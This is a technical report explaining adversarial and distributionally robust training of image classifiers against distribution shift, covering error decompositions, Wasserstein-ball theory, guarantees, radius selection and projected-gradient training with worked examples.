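# Training on worst-case inputs as a defence against distribution shift: effects on training error, test error and error on shifted data

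## Training error, test error and error on shifted data

Worst-case training trains a machine learning model on deliberately hard versions of its examples. At each step it searches, within a set limit, for altered inputs on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to do better on them. The best-known form, adversarial training, alters each input slightly, usually by following the gradient of the model's loss. Worst-case data augmentation allows larger changes that should not change the label, such as rotating a photograph or altering its colours.

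Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against people who deliberately tamper with inputs. Some users now expect no attacker but adopt it to protect against distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Whether it helps depends on several error rates, which are easy to confuse.

### Loss, training error and test error

An image classifier gives each photograph a score for every class. A loss function compares those scores with the correct label and returns a number that is low when the correct class has a high score and rises as the model becomes more confidently wrong. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, often many millions of them, to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. At each step, it computes which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on a handful of examples,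 then makes that change.

Most users care about the error, which is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies. Training minimises the loss, a smooth substitute for the error, because the number of mistakes changes in whole steps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow.

Training error is the error on the examples the model learned from. Test error is the error on examples from the same distribution that were not used in training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, keeps the two separate with the rule that "anything goes on the training set", while the test set is used only to rank the finished models.

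Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that training error is a biased estimate of error on the wider population, because the model depends on the same examples used to calculate that error. For example, a large network trained on a ten-class image set with random labels can memorise all the labels and reach zero training error, while its test error is 90%, no better than guessing. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. In classical theory, it stays small for simple models with plenty of data and widens as models become more complex or examples scarcer.

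Test error is also an estimate, and it is unbiased as long as nobody tunes the model on the test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, sampling error shifts the figure by at most about one percentage point in either direction at 95% confidence. A ten-point difference between two test sets of that size therefore needs another explanation.

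### Kinds of distribution shift

Low test error indicates low error in use only if the source distribution, which the training data came from, matches the target distribution, which the model meets afterwards. In their survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider that the two rarely match in practice. The shift gap is the error on data from the target distribution minus the error on the ordinary test set. Its size depends a good deal on how the data changed.

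The simplest case is corruption, where the image gets worse but the scene and its label stay the same. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the ImageNet-C benchmark by using software to apply 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions, which include motion blur, fog, frost and heavy JPEG compression, each have five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on them, because the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions absent from their training data.

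A newly collected test set is a subtler shift because it is unintended. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period and gave paid labellers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model they tested dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels, which suggests that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models were sensitive to small choices in how people clean a dataset.

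With a new domain, the data come from a place, device or setting that is absent from the training set. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built on real shifts, includes photographs from camera traps, the motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The task is to name one of 182 animal species. The training set covers more than 200 cameras and the test photographs come from others, with different light, angles, vegetation and mixtures of animals. Zhang, Phillips and colleagues, in *WILDS ICML*, a set of slides on the benchmark, give a macro F1 score of 47.0% on familiar cameras and 31.0% on new ones. (Macro F1 averages over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.)

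In the last kind of shift, the data contain the same groups in different proportions, and any cue that was reliable only in the larger groups stops working. In the conference version of the same benchmark, *WILDS* (2021), a model tested on satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, its worst region. Its error would rise if the images changed from mostly from the Americas to mostly from Africa.

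Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), isolates the role of one cue, the background. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and in the training pictures the type of bird correlates closely with the background. The background is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies the label in training but may not in the target distribution. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) explain in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that models that rely on the background perform poorly on birds pictured against the background typical of the other type.

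Average test error can hide a high error rate in a small group. In an invented example, 95% of test images have the usual background, and the model misclassifies 2% of them and 40% of the rest. Its test error is 3.9%. On a target set with equal numbers from each group, its error rises to 21%, although the model and its error rate in each group are unchanged.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

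None of these shifts involves an opponent. An adversarial example does: it is an input that looks almost identical to a natural one and that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong. A change too faint for a person to notice can be enough. To make the threat precise, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing a perturbation set, which lists every alteration the adversary may make. A common choice allows a change to every pixel of at most ε, where ε might be, say, 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They then state the aim of training as

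$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss, S the perturbation set, δ one alteration from S, and 𝔼 the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted alteration that most increases the loss on each example. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst losses low. If S contained only the alteration "change nothing", the formula would reduce to ordinary training.

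In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The procedure takes a batch of training examples, searches for an alteration of each one that gives the current model a high loss, and updates the parameters on the altered batch as though it were ordinary data. It has to search again at every step because an alteration that caused an error a thousand steps ago may no longer do so.

If a model's worst-case loss were near zero, no alteration in S would fool it on inputs like those in the data. This guarantee would not cover changes outside S, such as most fog, which can change most pixels by far more than ε. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over the kinds of damage that occur in the world, weighted by how often they occur, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change, tailored to the model. A model may improve on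 one measure without improving on the other.

Clean error is the error on unmodified inputs, and robust error is the error after replacing each input with the worst version of it in the perturbation set. Both can be measured on training, test and shifted data, which gives six figures.

| | Training set | Test set | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | training images as they are | test images as they are | for example, foggy images as they are |
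| Robust error | worst permitted version of each training image | worst permitted version of each test image | worst permitted version of each foggy image |

Robust error cannot be lower than clean error on the same data, because the permitted alterations include leaving the image unchanged. Measured robust error may be lower than the true value, however, because an attack can fail to find the worst alteration.

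"Clean" means free of adversarial changes, so clean data may also be shifted data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested them on soundscapes from unattended microphones, which pick up wind, traffic and several species at once. Their "clean" test results therefore belong in the top right cell of the table. Adversarial training raised average precision there by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training. They scored resistance to attacks separately. The top right cell matters most to someone who is worried about changing conditions but not about attackers, and a better figure in the bottom row is no substitute for a better one there. Wang and colleagues describe cases where resistance to attacks and performance on shifted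 data diverge because adversarial training makes a model rely more on a spurious feature.

### Splitting the error on shifted data

The definitions of the two gaps fit together into an identity:

*error on shifted data = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap*

Shifted error equals training error, plus test error minus training error, plus shifted error minus test error, because the other terms cancel. This identity holds for any model without further assumptions. It works for clean error and for robust error, as long as all the terms are of the same kind. The two kinds are easy to mix by mistake because the error logged during adversarial training is normally robust error. Subtracting that from clean test error gives a gap that may be negative and means very little.

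Recht and colleagues used a similar split for the drop in accuracy on their new test sets, but with three parts: the effect of over-tuning to the old test set, the effect of the changed distribution, and random sampling error (which they called the "generalization gap"). All three fall inside what this report calls the shift gap. They ruled out sampling error because the drops were too large. Over-tuning should have hurt the most recent models most, since those had the longest history of adjustment to the old test sets, but the models with the highest original accuracy tended to lose least. That left the changed distribution as the main cause.

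Comparing two ways of training shows why the split is useful. The figures below are invented, and all are clean errors.

| | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2% | 8% |
| Generalisation gap | 4 points | 3 points |
| Test error | 6% | 11% |
| Shift gap | 18 points | 13 points |
| Error on shifted data | 24% | 24% |

Worst-case training raised training error by 6 points. It narrowed the gap between training and test error by 1 point and the gap between test error and error on shifted data by 5 points. As a result, test error rose from 6% to 11%, while error on shifted data stayed at 24%. Reporting only the gaps would make the method look successful, even though the user is worse off on data like the training data and no better off on shifted data.

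Published work shows that the gap between two errors can be a misleading measure of robustness. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and accept that a model which does very badly on both therefore counts as robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the opposite case when they compared AlexNet, an early deep network, with the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50 had the lower error on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%, and its errors on corrupted images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. Yet their measure of how much each model's error rose above its clean error suggested that robustness had, if anything, declined. ResNet-50 would still have been the better choice for use in bad weather, because it made fewer errors on corrupted images.

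Error on shifted data is also hard to interpret on its own. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 75.20% accuracy for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. A model with that score could have 77% or 95% accuracy on uncorrupted images, and the two cases would need quite different fixes.

The worst-case model in the table arguably deserves some credit. Across the ordinary models that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a one-point difference in accuracy on the old test set went with a difference of about 1.7 points on the new one. If the same relationship held here, a model 5 points worse on the ordinary test set would be about 8 points worse on the shifted one, but this model matches the ordinary model there. Researchers use the term effective robustness for accuracy on shifted data above that of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. This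 result justifies studying the method further, but is hardly enough to justify deploying the model.

### Why worst-case training might help

A defence against tampering might also help with fog or a new camera, because a mild shift can be treated as moving each data point a short way in an unknown direction. If the model's loss barely rises when every training point moves in the worst direction available, it should barely rise in whichever direction the real shift takes. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* to prepare a model for unknown domains by training it against the worst distribution within a set distance of the source. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) proved that a model whose loss is stable around its training points also does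 well on distributions close to the training distribution. They measured closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average effort needed to move one distribution onto the other, so the result only covers shifts that are small by that measure. Yi and colleagues say their bound gives no guarantee for ImageNet-R, a test set of cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, because most of the pixels change.

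## Choosing the worst case and what it guarantees

Yi and colleagues' result covers only distributions near the training distribution, so its value depends on what counts as near. Anyone who uses worst-case training must first define this by choosing which altered inputs or distributions the search may consider. That choice determines which real shifts the training could prepare a model for and how much anyone can prove about the outcome.

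### Four ways to limit the adversary

The most common limit caps the change to each pixel at ε. The allowed inputs form a norm ball around the original, where a norm is a measure of the size of a change. The norm here is the largest change to any single pixel; the Euclidean norm is instead the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε at 8 brightness steps, the ball includes images with faint sensor noise or light compression, but not a photograph turned by five degrees. A person hardly notices the turn, but it changes pixels along sharp edges by far more than 8 steps.

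A set of transformations can cover that case. The designer lists operations such as rotation, cropping and colour change and gives each a range, and the adversary picks the worst setting. Such a set could cover tilted cameras or warmer evening light, but not shifts outside the list. The designer therefore has to foresee the kind of shift, though not its exact amount.

Volpi and colleagues instead measure distance in the model's feature space. They compare two images by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to calculate the class scores. They argue that distances between these learned features typically correspond to differences in meaning. Adding colour to a greyscale digit changes most of its pixels, but if the features barely change, the coloured digit lies within a small ball around the original. The ball therefore depends on what the model has already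 learned, which may be a weakness. If a bird classifier relies on the background, the same bird in a new setting lies far from the original in feature space, and a small ball excludes the shift that would cause the most errors.

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the training distribution as a whole can move, so the adversary may move some examples much further than others. Suppose there are 100 images and the average squared distance they move may be at most 1. The adversary can move every image by 1, or move one image by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged. The second option resembles a network of cameras in which one has a dirty lens.

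Yi and colleagues prove that if we measure the distance between distributions by the largest move of any input instead of the average move, the worst distribution within distance r gives exactly the same loss as moving each input separately to the worst point within a norm ball of radius r. Ordinary adversarial training therefore already guards against distribution shifts, but only those in which no image moves far.

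| Limit | What the adversary may do | Shifts it could contain | Shifts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | change each input slightly | faint noise, light compression | rotation, dense fog, new places |
| Set of transformations | pick the worst setting of listed operations | tilted cameras, different lighting | anything not on the list |
| Feature-space ball | make any change that moves the features a short way | new colours or styles, if the features barely react | changes to cues the model relies on |
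| Wasserstein ball | spend an average budget across the data | mild changes to all inputs, severe ones to a few | severe changes to most inputs |

Changes in class proportions need separate treatment. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) sets the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so the adversary can alter a picture of a dog but cannot relabel it as a cat. Volpi and colleagues do the same. Every distribution in the ball therefore has the same class proportions as the training data. If deer make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, the ball does not contain the target, however large its radius. This omission matters in practice because camera traps in new places photograph different mixtures of animals. Methods that reweight existing groups of data address such changes more directly, and a later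 section covers them.

### From a worst distribution to a worst version of each example

Distributionally robust optimisation means minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Write z for an input together with its label, L(θ, z) for the loss, P₀ for the training distribution and ρ for the radius. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,Z)\big]$$

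where "sup", the supremum, is in effect the maximum. The distance W_c comes from a transport plan M, which lists how much probability goes from each source point z₀ to each new point z. If c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving one unit, the distance is the expected cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c(Z,Z_0)\big]$$

For a deep network, a direct search over all these distributions is intractable. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the fixed limit ρ with a price γ. The adversary may choose any distribution at all, but pays γ for each unit of transport cost:

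$$\sup_{P}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,Z)\big]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\Big\}$$

A larger penalty on distance from the training data keeps the worst-case inputs closer to it. This penalised form is much easier to handle because it splits into a separate problem for each training example.

To see why, substitute the definition of the distance. Subtracting the cost of the cheapest plan is the same as letting the adversary choose the plan that leaves it best off, so the expression becomes

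$$\sup_{P}\ \sup_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[L(\theta,Z)-\gamma\,c(Z,Z_0)\big]$$

Here the plan M must start from P₀ and end at P. Because the adversary chooses P, the requirement to end at P doesn't restrict M. The adversary can pick any plan that starts from P₀, and P is the distribution that plan produces.

A plan that starts from P₀ amounts to an instruction for each source point about where to send its mass. The instruction for one point places no constraint on the instruction for another. For a given z₀, the best the adversary can do is send all the mass to the z with the highest value of L(θ, z) − γc(z, z₀), since spreading it over several places gives an average, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Doing this for every point gives

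$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_0\sim P_0}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta,Z_0)\big],\qquad \varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The supremum over distributions has become an average of maxima, so the trainer runs a separate search for each training example and averages the results. This is nearly the min-max procedure of adversarial training, except that it penalises the distance an input moves instead of setting a hard limit on it.

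The same quantity also solves the original problem with a fixed radius. For any distribution P inside the ball, ρ − W_c(P, P₀) is zero or positive, so adding γ times this amount to the expected loss cannot lower it. The sum is γρ plus the penalised objective, and can therefore be no greater than γρ plus the average of φ. This holds for every γ ≥ 0, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the best choice of γ closes the gap completely:

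$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,Z)\big]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta,Z_0)\big]\Big\}$$

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let the loss be 2x, let the cost of moving from x₀ to x be half the squared distance, and let γ = 4. The adversary maximises

$$2x-2(x-x_0)^2$$

The slope of the objective is 2 − 4(x − x₀), which is zero when x is 0.5 above x₀. Moving x from x₀ to that point raises the loss by 1 and the penalty by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so the objective rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

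The formula for a fixed radius gives the same result. Moving each point by 0.5 has a transport cost of half of 0.25, or 0.125. If ρ = 0.125, the expression in braces exceeds the original average loss by 0.125γ + 2/γ. This is smallest at γ = 4, where it equals 1, exactly the amount the loss rose when the points moved. So γ = 4 and ρ = 0.125 describe the same adversary for this model. In a neural network, the radius that matches a given γ changes during training, so someone who fixes γ learns only afterwards how much robustness it provided.

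### Why small worst-case changes act like a gradient penalty

Over a short enough distance, almost any smooth loss looks like the straight line in the example. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. Moving the input by δ raises the loss by about g·δ and costs (γ/2)‖δ‖². The best move for the adversary is δ = g/γ. The loss then rises by ‖g‖²/γ, the penalty takes back half of that, and

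$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)\approx L(\theta,z_0)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|g\|^2$$

With g = 2 and γ = 4, the extra term is 4/8 = 0.5, as before.

Volpi and colleagues use the same cost but print the constant as 1/γ, which would give 1 in the example, the rise in the loss before subtracting the penalty. The proof in their appendix gives the smaller constant. If β limits how fast the gradient can change, the extra term lies between ‖g‖²/(2(γ + β)) and ‖g‖²/(2(γ − β)), and both approach ‖g‖²/(2γ) as γ grows. The slip does not affect their method, which finds the altered images by gradient ascent and never uses the constant. But someone who used the printed constant to replace the search with an explicit penalty would set the penalty twice as strong as intended.

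Minimising φ therefore has about the same effect as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty for steepness. It favours a model whose loss is low at the training points and flat around them. The flatness might help against a mild shift in an unknown direction.

A norm ball adds a slightly different term to the objective. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the largest first-order rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 in three colours), so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large rise in the loss. A norm ball lets every input move equally far, whereas under a penalty on movement, an input whose gradient is twice as large moves twice as far and adds four times as much to the objective. The penalty therefore concentrates training on the places where the model is most sensitive.

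Volpi and colleagues show that, for the usual classification loss, the gradient in feature space is the difference between the final-layer weights of the correct class and the average of all the classes' weights, with each class counted in proportion to its predicted probability. The penalty is close to zero where the model is already confident and right. Unlike common regularisation methods, which pull all weights towards zero, it pulls the average towards the weights of the correct class.

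The approximation fails once inputs move far enough for the loss to curve, as they may in dense fog.

### What the theory guarantees

For the penalised form, Sinha and colleagues prove that training works as intended if the loss is smooth enough and the penalty weight γ is large enough. When γ is greater than β, the penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so each search for a worst case has a single peak that simple gradient ascent can find. Without smoothness, finding the worst case can be computationally intractable, as they show for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a sharp corner at zero.

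They also give a certificate for the whole neighbourhood of the source distribution. If the loss has an upper limit, then with high probability the worst expected loss within radius ρ is at most

$$\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_i)+\text{a term that shrinks as }1/\sqrt{n}$$

This bound holds for every model, radius and penalty at once, so a user can calculate the first two terms after training. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the last term may be too large for practical use where security is critical. They suggest applying the same duality to test examples to show how sensitive the model is around them.

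In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the search for the worst case had a single peak for 98% of the training examples, and every method they compared reached at least 99% test accuracy. But they aimed to resist changes too small to see. When the penalty for changing an input is low, which makes the adversary powerful, they describe their method as a heuristic like the others. It did worse than the other methods against large attacks.

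Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that this limitation undermines the guarantee. A penalty large enough to ensure a single peak keeps the altered inputs so close to the training points that the method hardly differs from ordinary training. They cite upper bounds of around a million on how fast AlexNet's output can change. The guarantee requires a bound on how fast the gradient changes, which is generally no easier to find. With a penalty coefficient of a million, a gradient of 2 would move an input by two millionths.

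Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues study the case in which the penalty for moving data is low and the adversary's objective has many peaks. In this case, starting a separate search from each training point wastes part of the adversary's budget. In one of their examples, searches from the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) end at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). Swapping the two destinations would produce the same altered data and cut the total squared distance from about 36.6 to 28.0. They prove that in a true worst case, no such swap can reduce the total. They propose two remedies. One lets the examples in a batch share the destinations they find, and the other moves the points with a network built to satisfy this rule.

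Better searches for the worst case improved on earlier robust methods, but not always on ordinary training. All seven robust methods in the comparison scored below ordinary training on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set that Recht and colleagues collected, and on CIFAR-10.2, a similar set. Ordinary training reached 93.12% accuracy on the original test set and 87.12% on CIFAR-10.1. The robust method that did best on CIFAR-10.1 reached 91.41% and 82.56%, so it had a higher error on the original test set and lost more accuracy under the shift. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, only the two new methods beat the ordinary model's average of 81.92%, with 83.23% and 82.77%.

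Yi and colleagues take a different route, which needs no particular training method. They ask how much the loss on each training input can rise or fall when the input moves within a norm ball of radius 2r. Call the average of these largest changes s. Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from the source, that the loss lies between 0 and M, that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same after the shift. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, every distribution reached by moving inputs at most r has an expected loss no greater than

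$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,z_i)+s+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of input values, and D is the width of the region, measured as the sum of the differences over all pixels.

The proof divides the region into small cells. A shifted input has moved at most r from a source input, and that source input lies within r of any training example in the same cell. The shifted input is therefore within 2r of a training example, where the model's loss is known to be stable. The last term accounts for cells that hold more or fewer training examples than expected.

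The theorem gives no usable figure for the error of an image classifier because the number of cells is too large. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, d is 3,072 and D can be just as large. If r is 8/255, the first quantity under the square root has more than 23 million digits, while the training set has only 50,000 images. Real images occupy only part of the region, which reduces D, but for the last term to fall below M, D would have to be about 0.0001, which is less than one brightness step on one pixel. A larger r reduces the number of cells but increases s, because few models keep a stable loss over large changes.

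A second version of the theorem covers Wasserstein balls that limit the average squared distance inputs move. A few inputs can still move far, so the model must be stable over a radius of 2r/s. Yi and colleagues note that s cannot be arbitrarily small, because the required region would then cover all the data and the model would have to give nearly the same output everywhere.

Adversarial training finds a model stable enough for the theorem to apply if the loss on worst-case training inputs can get close to zero, each inner search has a single peak, and training does not get stuck at poor solutions. The theorem then gives an upper bound on the model's loss after a shift. A model from ordinary training may have a loss below that bound, so an experiment is needed to determine which model does better.

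### When the guarantee covers a real shift

None of these results helps unless the target distribution is inside the ball or close to it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make this dependence explicit. They bound a model's excess loss on the target, meaning its loss there minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve. Apart from sampling error and the difference between the best achievable losses on source and target, the bound is

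$$K\times(\text{distance from the target to the ball})+\Lambda_r$$

K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data move. Λ_r is the amount by which the worst case in a ball of radius r raises the loss of the best source model. For ordinary training, the bound is K times the full distance from source to target, with no Λ_r term. Enlarging the ball reduces the first term until the ball reaches the target. Beyond that point, a larger radius only increases the Λ_r term.

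Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. All the training data have the value z = 1. The model is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − xz|. Ordinary training picks x = 1, which gives a loss of zero. An adversary with radius r increases the loss most by moving the data down to 1 − r, which makes the loss 1 − x(1 − r).

If r is less than 1, this worst-case loss is still lowest at x = 1, so robust training produces the same model as ordinary training, with the same error on any target. If r is greater than 1, the minimum jumps to x = 0. That model ignores its input and has a loss of 1 everywhere, even on the training data, where x = 1 has a loss of zero. In real problems the result usually falls between an unchanged model and a useless one, but the example shows that covering the target is not enough to make robust training worthwhile.

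In an older experiment by Yi and colleagues, the effect of worst-case training depended heavily on the type of shift. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with small per-pixel changes and tested it on the most severe corruptions. Accuracy under Gaussian noise, which resembles the changes used in training, rose from 34.75% to 80.18%. Accuracy fell from 67.03% to 41.00% in fog and from 36.83% to 16.10% under reduced contrast, both of which change large areas of the image together. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions still rose. The 2026 results of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fit this pattern, since accuracy improved on corruptions but fell on newly collected photographs.

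A second problem with enlarging the set to include more shifts is that the labels may no longer be correct. An infinite cost for changing the label stops the adversary from editing it, but the adversary can still alter the image until the label is wrong. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) examined this on CIFAR-10, citing earlier work that found that training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 therefore cannot make two such images identical, so a classifier can in principle get every altered training image right.

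Strong random cropping, colour changes and conversion to greyscale removed that separation. Some images contain areas of pure black or white, so a tight crop can turn pictures from two classes into the same blank square. No model can label both correctly, so training on them only blurs the boundary between the classes. Luo and colleagues studied random augmentations for a method that learns without labels. The danger is presumably greater when an adversary picks the augmentation, because it searches for high loss and an image that has lost its content has a high loss.

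### Choosing the radius

Even with a suitable kind of set, someone has to choose its size before seeing the target data. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to do this from the training data alone. Those data don't show how far the target data will differ from them. Volpi and colleagues faced the same problem. They trained several models with different penalties on distance from the training data, then used a rule of thumb to choose between them for each test input.

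Much of the statistical theory sets the radius so that the ball around a finite sample probably contains the distribution that produced it, and the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This protects against overfitting but offers little protection against a shift that remains however much source data one collects. It also works badly for images because, without further assumptions, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, going from one training image to 50,000 would reduce the radius by less than half a percent. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also describes such radii as potentially too conservative and dependent on unknown constants. It lists choosing the radius by validation and treating it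 as a design decision as alternatives.

Another proposal, from *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), is to use one model to predict the centre of the ball and a second to predict its radius. In controlled experiments, the resulting balls contained the true distribution about as often as intended, but they were not consistently smaller than those from other methods and did not consistently lead to better decisions.

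Partial knowledge of the shift helps more. Li and colleagues find that a Wasserstein ball is a good choice if the user knows roughly how far the data will move but not in which direction, with the ball's radius set to that distance. They also find that a related method, robust satisficing, can have the better bound if the user knows the direction but may badly underestimate the distance. For this method, the user sets an acceptable loss, and training makes any loss beyond it grow as slowly as possible as the data move away. Someone installing outdoor cameras before winter, for example, knows the direction of the shift, since the pictures will get darker, but not how far it will go.

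Without such knowledge, the remaining option is to try several radii. Yi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10-C, and accuracy on corrupted images first rose with the radius and then fell. They attribute the rise to the model becoming more stable, and the fall to the loss of clean accuracy eventually outweighing that gain. Validation images held back from the source tend to favour a radius that is too small, because accuracy on them reflects the loss of clean accuracy but not the benefit on shifted data. The user needs shifted validation data, preferably resembling the expected target but separate from the final test set.

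## Training on small worst-case changes to each input

Once the user has picked a perturbation set and a radius to try, adversarial training needs a way to find a bad alteration of every training image. The standard method, which Mądry and colleagues adopted, is projected gradient descent, although here it climbs the loss instead of descending it. With a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, one round of training goes as follows:

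1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Start each image at a random point in its perturbation set by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, so that any value more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value.
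5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the model's weights on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. If a pixel has an original brightness of 100 and ε is 8, a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108. The search uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so holding back on one pixel frees nothing for another.

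### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the worst point can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model has weights (2, −1) and predicts the label +1 when its score is positive and −1 otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the true label is +1, the prediction is correct and the margin (the label times the score) is also 0.8.

An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 lowers the first to 0.4, because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.3, because its weight is negative. The margin falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.371 to 0.474.

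Each coordinate can take away ε times the size of its weight, so in general

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

where b is a constant that the model adds to every score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this rule to write down adversarial training for logistic regression, though the loss they print is right only for the label +1. For −1 the penalty has the wrong sign, and the "attack" would increase the margin.

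The rule resembles a common way of keeping weights small, which adds the sum of their absolute values to the loss. But the rule subtracts the penalty from the margin, so the penalty fades on confident, correct predictions, as the feature-space penalty does. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the rule worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits, which would raise training error.

Random noise of the same size does much less harm than a worst-case change. If a coin toss decided whether each coordinate in the example went up or down by 0.1, the margin would change by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, and by zero on average. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with neural networks on MNIST digits, using changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and a network trained on random noise still misclassified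 86.2%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### From one step to several

In a linear model the gradient has the same sign everywhere, so a single step of size ε reaches the worst-case input. Goodfellow and colleagues took the same step in neural networks and called it the fast gradient sign method. They trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered images. On MNIST this also lowered the clean test error of a large network, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

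Training with the single-step attack failed badly on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way, with ε at 8 brightness levels. It correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of images altered by the single-step attack, and 0.0% of images altered by a search of seven smaller steps. The single-step attack therefore made images easier for this network to classify. A network trained with the seven-step search scored 56.1% against the single-step attack and 50.0% against the seven-step search.

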